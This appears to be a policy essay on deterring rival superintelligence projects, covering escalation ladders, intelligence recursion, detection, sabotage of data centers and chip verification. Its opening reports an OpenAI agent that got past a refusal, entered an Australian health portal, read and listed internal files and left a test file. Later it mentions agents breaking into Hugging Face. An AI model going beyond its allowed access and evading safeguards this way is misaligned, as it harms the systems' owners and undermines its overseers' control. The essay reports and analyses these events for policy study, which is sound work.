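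The Australian government took three months to find out that an OpenAI agent had breached its health portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed a government mailbox for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

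### If the portal had been Chinese

Both incidents are direct evidence that AI agents can go beyond their instructions, but neither victim was a rival of the United States. Suppose the agent in the Australian incident had instead entered a Chinese health ministry's server, and Chinese investigators had traced it to an American company. They would have found that it got past a refusal, read internal program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file, as it did in Australia. A spy preparing a larger operation might do the same. The innocent explanation, a question about medical spending, was in OpenAI's records, which the investigators could not have seen.

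Beijing would probably have treated the intrusion as ordinary espionage, much of which governments tolerate. It might still have responded with an intrusion of its own. Neither OpenAI nor the American government would have known about the first intrusion until August, so a Chinese response before then would have looked unprovoked. The misunderstanding would have been more dangerous if the agent had entered a network that carries nuclear launch orders.

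If Beijing had complained, Washington could have sincerely denied involvement and still not been believed, because Schelling's careful intruder also claims that a trespass was unauthorized. A channel for reporting AI incidents would not have helped at that stage, since the developer did not yet know about the incident. Publicity about rogue agents makes an honest denial more plausible, but it also gives a better cover story to a government that ordered an intrusion.

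Australia could treat the breach as a company's failure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a crime had occurred. A rival government would be less likely to believe that a leading American AI company had acted without official approval.

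Knowing who was responsible matters even more after a deadly attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants, including current and former US officials, advised the president after a simulated cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who had launched it. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognized that doing both would be very hard.

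The scenario was far worse than anything OpenAI's agents did in 2026, so it provides little evidence of how officials would react to the theft of some file names. Participants also learned that AI agents were responsible after one week of game time, sooner than officials could count on in a real attack. Before then, they could agree on some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Unlike a rapid mobilization near Taiwan, those measures would not threaten China. If a rogue agent had caused the attack, Chinese leaders would have to interpret such a mobilization without knowing what had prompted it.

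## Where a red line on advanced AI development could lie

A government may fear what a rival's AI project could become long before the project does any harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this fear can be the basis for deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

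### Why a rival might not wait

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that a state should fear a rival's attempt to build it whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone else can respond, such as sensors that expose submarines or a missile shield that stops retaliation. Both are very difficult to build today, but a superintelligence would supposedly do the research that makes them work.

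Unlike the argument about losing control, the argument about domination depends on the leader turning its research into new, working weapons before others catch up.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed name for a standoff in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. Proponents think the leading AI powers are already in this position. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage while the rival is still building, rather than the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

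*Superintelligence Strategy* outlines an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe:

1. Espionage against AI developers' offices, messages and devices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly degrading its training.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

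If both sides know the escalation ladder, a developer is less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. The ladder also lets the defender act in small steps. If it sabotages one training run and then another, it is using something close to salami tactics, and the developer's government has to decide which act of sabotage is worth fighting over.

### Research without researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues name as an activity to deter intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. They distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Together, the copies could do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

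Two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If the leader is six months ahead and its research then runs ten times as fast for a year, it makes ten years of ordinary progress while its rival makes one, and the gap grows to nine and a half years. This assumes that the rival can't copy the results or start its own recursion, and that the leader has enough chips to run experiments at the faster pace.

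They also consider recursion a likely way to lose control, because AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight. A single red line could therefore address both dangers. The original proposal does not rule out recursion forever, and ends by describing a slow version that several countries could supervise together.

### Five stages in one laboratory

Suppose AI writes a tenth of a laboratory's code, then half, then nearly all of it. Later it starts choosing which experiments to run, and finally it runs the research with nobody directing it. Only the last stage is intelligence recursion, but a rival may have reason to worry earlier.

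Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, shows why. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. With AI that works 100 times as fast as people, the formula gives:

| Share of research work done by AI | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 9 times |
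| 99 percent | 50 times |
| 100 percent | 100 times |

A laboratory that has automated 90 percent of its work has nearly the tenfold speedup in Hendrycks's example, but it has not crossed a red line set at full automation, because people still do the remaining tenth. METR (2026) raised a related objection to a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, which it thought had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

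The formula also shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure. If writing code takes up 40 percent of a laboratory's work, AI that writes all of it at 100 times human speed makes the laboratory only about 1.7 times as fast. The formula simplifies real laboratories, where people can move to other tasks and experiments still need time on the chips.

Maass's model gives a rough way to decide when a rival should act. Suppose the rival counts domination as a loss of 100 and the consequences of attacking a data center as a loss of 10. It attacks if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than 10:

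- **AI writes half the code.** The rival sees a 5 percent chance that the project leads to domination, an expected loss of 5. Even an attack that was certain to work would not be worth it.
- **AI chooses the experiments.** The chance of domination is now 40 percent. An attack with an even chance of success would prevent an expected loss of 20, so the rival attacks.
- **AI has been running the research for some time.** The chance is 80 percent, but an attack has only one chance in ten of stopping the project. It would prevent an expected loss of 8, so the rival holds back again.

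With other numbers, the rival might attack at the last stage too. But the example shows how a government could move from thinking it is too early to attack to thinking it is too late, with little time in between. Milder responses make sense sooner. A covert operation that involved a loss of only 1 would be worth trying at the first of these stages if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success.

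### Where the developers are now

Anthropic's published figures suggest that it has passed the coding stages. Before February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80 percent, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic therefore passed through the first two stages, and most of the third, in about 15 months.

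Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

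Choosing experiments is harder for the models, which Anthropic says still lack "research taste", the judgment to decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor.

The company has since tried to measure the share of its research that AI leads. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which reports its safety tests, still places the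 model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Both findings can be true because an AI that completes most of an assigned task may still be unable to replace the person who assigned it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written about the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These statements suggest that a Chinese laboratory could also approach the red line, though they do not show how far either company has got.

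Anthropic's index shows why an earlier line would be awkward. If China had threatened to respond once AI led a quarter of an American laboratory's research, Anthropic would have crossed the line by August, and Beijing could have learned of it from a company blog post in September. Anthropic estimated that share by reviewing its own internal documents and Slack messages, so another method might have put the company below the line.

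### Too vague, or too late

MIRI objects that such lines are unclear, hard to monitor and come too late. Waiting until AI can run the research leaves almost no margin for error, because a developer could quickly switch AI from ordinary programming to that research. The breakout time, from the detectable start of a forbidden activity to its completion, could be very short.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years. If Abecassis is right, clearer wording would hardly help, because a rival government might not have time to learn of the recursion and decide whether to attack a data center. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days just to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

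MIRI also finds a circular argument in the original proposal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but this would be deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of escalation.

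MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A rival can monitor factories and buildings more easily than research, and would have more time to respond. In Altman's terms, such a line would be more verifiable but more arbitrary, because the same chips can run chatbots or a recursion. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of AI's benefits. An early line also makes the threat to enforce it less believable, since few governments would risk war over chips that might never run anything dangerous.

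### The power-grid comparison

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line drawn in advance. A state can start with a somewhat vague line and then explain in continuing talks how it would respond to particular developments. If the talks fail, the state can use early, limited sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far. They accept that some lines, such as a rival reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), are too vague to be useful.

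Hendrycks and Khoja compare a red line on AI development to American deterrence of cyberattacks. US generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and that no rival seems interested in finding the limit.

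This is a good argument that red lines need not all be precise, but much weaker evidence that a vague line would stop AI research. A large blackout is obvious within minutes, so the uncertainty is mostly about how bad it must be to bring retaliation, but a rival watching an AI laboratory may not know that anything has changed.

The incentives also differ. Most governments would gain little from cutting off power to American cities in peacetime, so they might hold back even without a nuclear threat. An AI developer can gain every time it automates more of its research, so it would have to give up something useful to stay below the line. The generals were also threatening retaliation after an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja tell critics not to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. That makes the grid an odd comparison for them to rely on.

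Smaller attacks have continued elsewhere. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, said that criminals had used AI that year to attack water and power systems in several unnamed cities around the world. These attacks are little evidence that the American threat failed, since it was aimed at far more destructive ones. They do suggest that a red line against catastrophic attacks leaves many smaller ones undeterred.

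Early sabotage may also fail as a warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs often have unpredictable results, which would help conceal an attack. But a developer that blames a software bug won't know it has been warned. To make the warning clear, the saboteur would have to reveal itself, which would make the attack more provocative. A single Chinese destroyer confused the American side in RAND's wargame, and a corrupted training file would be much easier to misread.

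Talks could reduce this confusion. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The two governments might use it to explain an accident, but they would have to speak much more frankly to tell each other which research they would sabotage.

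### A thousand small steps

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a single dangerous moment will arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, from "a thousand incremental steps." AI might become superhuman at programming while remaining less useful in biology or strategic decision-making, where outcomes depend on many interacting causes. Even a brilliant discovery could take years to matter, because people would have to validate it and factories would have to turn it into products. No step would let one country dominate the others, so none would be worth a preventive war.

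He recognizes that leaders might still attack if they wrongly expected a sudden loss of power. He also says his view could change if a single profound threshold appeared. He proposes restraint and resilience instead of threats.

Gradual progress is less reassuring for the country that falls behind. In Fearon's basic model, State 2 accepts one small loss after another until it has nothing left, but in Krainin's model, a long, slow decline can lead to war. Mazarr's gradualism explains why a government might never find the right moment to attack, but a government that foresaw the whole series of small steps might attack without waiting for that moment.

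Measurements by Epoch AI, a research group, partly test his prediction. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, up from the previous high of 169. At the earlier pace, that five-point gain would have taken a little over four months.

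This was faster than the trend but still a fairly small step. It also didn't give Anthropic a lasting lead on the index, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched the score by November 19 (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). The measurements so far fit Mazarr's picture better than one in which a developer suddenly leaves everyone else behind. But both companies are American, so the tie is weak evidence of how quickly a Chinese developer could catch up.

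### How a steady score can hide a jump

A country's power can jump even if the index rises steadily, because an overall score can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. In a simple average of 20 abilities, a 60-point gain in hacking would add only 3 points. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but any single score leaves out such detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics. Nobody could have predicted those achievements from a five-point rise in the index.

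The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model may already be a real example. Anthropic withheld the model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A rival might fear that ability more than any benchmark score. But it was only one skill and fell well short of a strategic monopoly, so the example also supports Mazarr's view that progress will be uneven.

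As with the 100 launchers, small gains in reliability can make a large practical difference. If an AI must get 100 steps right in a row, raising its reliability at each step from 99 to 99.9 percent more than doubles its chance of success. A test that scored each step separately would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

The index also measures what a model can do rather than how much research its developer has handed over to it. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. At its usual pace, the best score on Epoch's index would have risen about seven points in those six months.

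A self-reinforcing acceleration in AI development could look ordinary at first. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before. The next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, which an observer might put down to chance, but the tenth takes less than two months. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could stop the acceleration long before then. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether such feedback could sustain itself, which cannot be determined from two years of steady scores.

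### What Chinese officials have said

Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the AI competition as gradual and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, similarly wrote that China's leadership so far seemed to favor putting AI to practical use, whereas superintelligence had become the dominant aim in the United States. Her comments appear in *China's AI Strategy*, in her introduction to an essay by the Chinese scholar Di.

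Chinese officials have taken the possibility of a sudden jump in AI capabilities seriously. In 2025, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources, copy itself and eventually compete with humanity for control. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* adds that the regulator's 2026 update described AI as increasingly capable of deception. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

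The November essay in *Qiushi* went further, saying that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

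An essay in *Qiushi* called for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to remain under human control. Like the World Economic Forum's red lines, these are rules for AI, and the essay did not threaten to sabotage a country that broke them. It also opposed placing one country's security above that of others. Xi Jinping made a similar point in July, which Mint read as a veiled criticism of American chip controls.

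Some Chinese scholars reject the nuclear comparison. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that it hides differences between the technologies, and that thinking of AI as a new Cold War leaves out countries other than the United States and China. In a People's Daily (2026) interview, however, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against an arms race and said he would rather slow down a little to make AI safe.

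These statements are better evidence that China fears losing control of AI than that it would attack an American laboratory for getting ahead. Catching up remains a priority for China, and some Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat still seemed distant. China might also keep any plans for sabotage secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on its data centers, so public statements may be weak evidence of what those agencies are doing.

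After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website called loss of control a real risk and cited the incident as an example of what can happen when a government lets the market guide AI and pays too little attention to safety. If Chinese leaders believe that an American laboratory is about to lose control of a much more powerful system, they could still see this as a threat to China, even if they don't expect the United States to dominate anyone.

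## Whether a rival could detect the approach and stop it

A government can stop a rival's AI project only if it notices the danger in time and can interfere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that whether states could hold each other back by threatening sabotage depends on how much they can see of each other's projects, how well they can disrupt them, and how long a breakout takes. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, would prefer an international halt to dangerous AI development, partly because they think mutual sabotage carries a high risk of war.

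The three conditions can be combined by adding up the time each one takes. Suppose a developer needs four months to finish some forbidden research, and its rival needs three months to detect the research, one to decide what to do and two to sabotage it. The rival needs six months in total, two more than the developer.

| Date | Developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Begins the research | Notices nothing |
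| April 1 | Has one month left | Detects the research |
| May 1 | Finishes | Decides on sabotage |
| July 1 | Has had the finished system for two months | Completes the sabotage |

The developer can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to fear the threat, even if the rival fully intends to carry it out. Deciding instantly would save the rival only one of its six months. If the rival had the sabotage ready to launch at once, it would finish on May 1, the same day as the developer. Only faster detection would be enough on its own, and the rival would have to notice the research in less than a month.

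A rival that is slow to notice falls even further behind during an intelligence recursion. If research runs ten times as fast as usual and the rival takes three months to notice, the developer will have made two and a half years of ordinary progress by then.

### What a rival can see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project for a rival to detect. A conventional data center can occupy around 100,000 square feet, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, and one built for advanced AI can be much larger. It also needs a reliable electricity supply and cannot be moved. A foreign government can photograph the construction, estimate the power consumption and try to trace purchases of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a good deal now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips.

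A rival that can see a data center's hardware still cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running automated research. Satellite images also cannot show a better algorithm or an unreleased model. Anthropic publishes a figure for how much of its research Claude leads, but it could stop, and no one could work out that figure from the company's electricity bills.

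The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold bases his criticism of MAIM on this gap. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips and buildings. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. It surprised senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers. They found out because DeepSeek released the model, and could have found out much later if the company had kept it for its own research.

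A government with such poor information could miss real progress or raise a false alarm. American spies, for example, might fail to learn of a powerful new model design in China. In a false alarm that Arnold imagines, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate plans for sabotage, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Without better information, a government can reduce false alarms only by missing more real threats, and vice versa. Suppose its analysts receive 1,000 suspicious reports, 20 of which concern a real bid for superintelligence. If they flag 90 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, they catch 18 real bids but also raise 98 false alarms, so about five alarms in six are false. A stricter standard might catch half of the real cases and flag only 1 percent of the harmless ones. False alarms would fall to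 about 10, but the analysts would miss 10 real bids instead of 2.

Arnold fears that this uncertainty could push both sides to strike first, since each would expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough. This seems overstated, because a government would gain little protection by attacking first. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons a rival would use to retaliate, but sabotaging a data center would leave the rival's missiles and hackers untouched. The stronger reason to act early is that a government that waits for better evidence may find that the research is already finished.

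A rival would also have many sites to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task because Western laboratories have lax security, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. But leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can study them. Either government might spread false information to make its progress look slower. The spying could itself cause a crisis, because spying to monitor a model looks much like spying to steal it.

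In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists reasons to expect China to follow American research closely, but adds that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. He notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI can grow into superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore have good information about an American project and still fail to see it as a threat.

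### A discovery that outsiders could not see

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

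A weakness in widely used cryptography could help any intelligence agency read its rivals' messages. Two companies had such a discovery for some time before the public knew of it, and counting their data centers would not have revealed it. If China had drawn a red line at AI that could find such weaknesses, both companies would have crossed it before China had any public evidence.

Chinese intelligence may have known more than the public did. The discovery falls well short of a breakout to superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they found posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American cryptography standards, which both companies are now hurrying to adopt. They also pointed out that there are laboratories outside the United States. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, a third laboratory might do the same, perhaps without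 announcing it.

Even the American government seems to have had little warning. The companies told it about the weaknesses after finding them, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both to suspend their cryptography research. The companies would not have told a foreign government, so it would have had even less time to respond.

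### Whether sabotage would work

Supporters of MAIM think rivals could easily disrupt a large AI project, because it needs many chips concentrated in a few places. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone. Some of their points build on *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND.

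One objection is that a developer could protect its work from sabotage by training a model across many sites or moving its chips into hardened underground centers. There is a good reply in Delaney's own later essay. These measures would take a lot of time and money and might let the rival catch up. The threat of sabotage would then slow the developer even if no attack could have succeeded.

A developer could also recover from sabotage by rebuilding a destroyed data center or moving the training to another, so an attack would delay the project without ending it. The rival might then have to attack again, after the developer had learned from the first attack. Barnett and Scher ask whether states would eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other as defenses improved, in which case the threat of sabotage would work for only a few years.

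A government may also struggle to tell who sabotaged its AI project. Governments can usually tell who has launched a nuclear missile, but Wildeford and Delaney expect that advanced AI will be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods of attack. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little chance of competing. An American government that found a corrupted training run might therefore blame China for Russian sabotage.

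The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. The United States has threatened to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China would have to consider that threat. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data center would be more provocative than a cyberattack. If the United States expects China to hold back for this reason, China's threat of sabotage will not deter it.

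Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in this chain of events. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's judgments, and raising each to 80 percent would roughly double the result, to 51 percent. Delaney also points out that the steps are connected, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

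### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Until 2026, there was little evidence of how well AI work would survive physical attack. In early March, drone strikes in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The United States and Israel also attacked data centers in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which cites Bloomberg.

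The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Amazon sites did military work and unknown whether the attacks hindered any military's use of AI. However, Mint reported that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work in other regions.

Russia and Ukraine began targeting each other's data centers in the autumn. On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost. Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Scientific American that only about one in twenty customers noticed any effect, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

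Ukraine then struck five Russian data centers between October 8 and 18. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services. One belonged to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and one to the social network VKontakte. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the first Yandex site housed two of the company's three supercomputers, including one that ranked 19th in the world. Yandex had practiced for losing one data center but lost the use of three in four days.

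Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by using its other data centers. Outside experts expect the damage to its AI development to last much longer, because sanctions and a worldwide shortage make the chips hard to replace. Yandex has not disclosed its losses, so the experts are relying on satellite images and informed guesses.

In these cases, AI is a target, and the Yandex strikes partly support the view that large AI projects are fragile. Companies can move email and taxi bookings to spare servers, but few have a spare supercomputer. Russia was an unusually easy target, though, because it requires companies to store data in the country. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business also estimated that 80 percent of Russian data centers are in or around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones (Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire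 on Moscow*). An American developer could buy replacement chips legally and rent capacity in friendly countries. Ukraine already has this advantage because many of its services run on Amazon's cloud and can move abroad quickly (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*).

The attacks are weaker evidence about the risk of war, since every attacker was already fighting one, but they do show how quickly a tacit limit can disappear. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that both sides had treated data centers as an informal red line until Putin chose to hit Ukraine's. If he is right, the limit held for more than four years of war, and Ukraine's main retaliation came about two weeks after Russia broke it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also describes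 the Yandex strikes as retaliation.

Wildeford and Delaney argued that governments regard training AI as normal but missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Their claim about strikes is now less convincing in wartime, but it still holds in peacetime, when a strike on an American data center would have no precedent to make it look routine.

### Secure against thieves, open to rivals

States can watch and sabotage a laboratory only if its security has gaps. Barnett and Scher conclude that MAIM needs partial security, strong enough to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see progress and interfere with it.

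Such gaps could be stabilizing. A government that can look inside a project it fears may learn that the project is harmless. If the project is dangerous, a cyberattack may be enough to stop it, so the government has less need for missiles. Delaney therefore suggests to people who want MAIM to work that laboratories should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity.

But a gap that lets a spy watch a model may also let the spy copy it. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could help China remain competitive even if its own developers fell behind. This might calm Chinese leaders, who would have less reason to fear American domination. But theft would also put a powerful model in the hands of whoever obtained the copy, and an American government that discovered it might respond by closing every gap it could find.

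The most dangerous moment could come when a laboratory closes its security gaps. Suppose an American laboratory announces that in six months it will be secure against even the best foreign hackers. A Chinese government that had been content to watch would have six months to act or lose the chance. Its position would resemble that of the declining states in the bargaining models. A laboratory that was secure from the beginning would not create this deadline, although its rivals would have to guess what was inside.

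Unequal security is a further problem. If Arnold is right that Western laboratories are easier to penetrate, China could follow American projects fairly well, while the United States would have to guess about China's. The United States would then be more likely to raise a false alarm, and China would be better able to sabotage its rival's projects.

### Lengthening the breakout

States could make slow detection less dangerous by making a breakout take longer. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If the forbidden research requires a fixed amount of computation, removing a third of the developer's chips would extend a four-month breakout to six months, which is only as long as the rival needs to respond. Removing half would extend it to eight months, two more than the rival needs.

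The margin could vanish even if the number of chips stayed the same. If the developer's researchers found an algorithm that needed half as much computation, the breakout would take four months again, and the rival would probably not know. A chip limit would therefore have to tighten as algorithms improved, but outsiders cannot easily measure that improvement.

Existing models create a harder problem. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI can automate AI research, a breakout could happen very quickly even with few chips, so countries might have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones. A model is a set of computer files, so inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

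The length of a breakout also depends on how fast AI advances. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. That range is too wide to be reassuring, since a response that takes six months would come in time for a two-year breakout but not a four-month one.

### What verification could prove

Rivals that wanted faster warning than spies can give might agree to inspect each other. Arms control has precedents for this, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. Flights over a data center would not reveal what its chips were doing, so some researchers want to get evidence from the chips themselves.

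*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry an extra "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could report what the chip had done or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. The table compares this idea with simpler methods.

| Method | What it could prove | What it would miss | What exists |
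|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That someone is building a large data center | What the chips are doing | In use |
| A registry of chips | How many declared chips each country has, and where | Secret factories and stockpiles | A proposal |
| Guarantee processors | Whether a chip followed the agreed rules | Chips without the processor, and new ideas in researchers' heads | Related commercial technology, but no design that rivals trusted when Aarne and Petrie wrote |

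Chip companies already sell security features that could do part of the job, but Aarne and Petrie expect most of them to be too weak. Companies design these features to resist less determined attackers than a foreign intelligence agency, and usually rush to release the next chip. An international body would have to approve a stronger design, supervise the factories and keep track of AI chips made without the processor. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but a highly reliable one would take longer.

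Neither side would want to rely on a chip designed only by the other, since it might contain a hidden flaw. One solution is to give each chip two guarantee processors, one from each side, and shut the chip down if their results differ. The processors would presumably sign their reports cryptographically, so the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are a good reason to build them around the newer standards.

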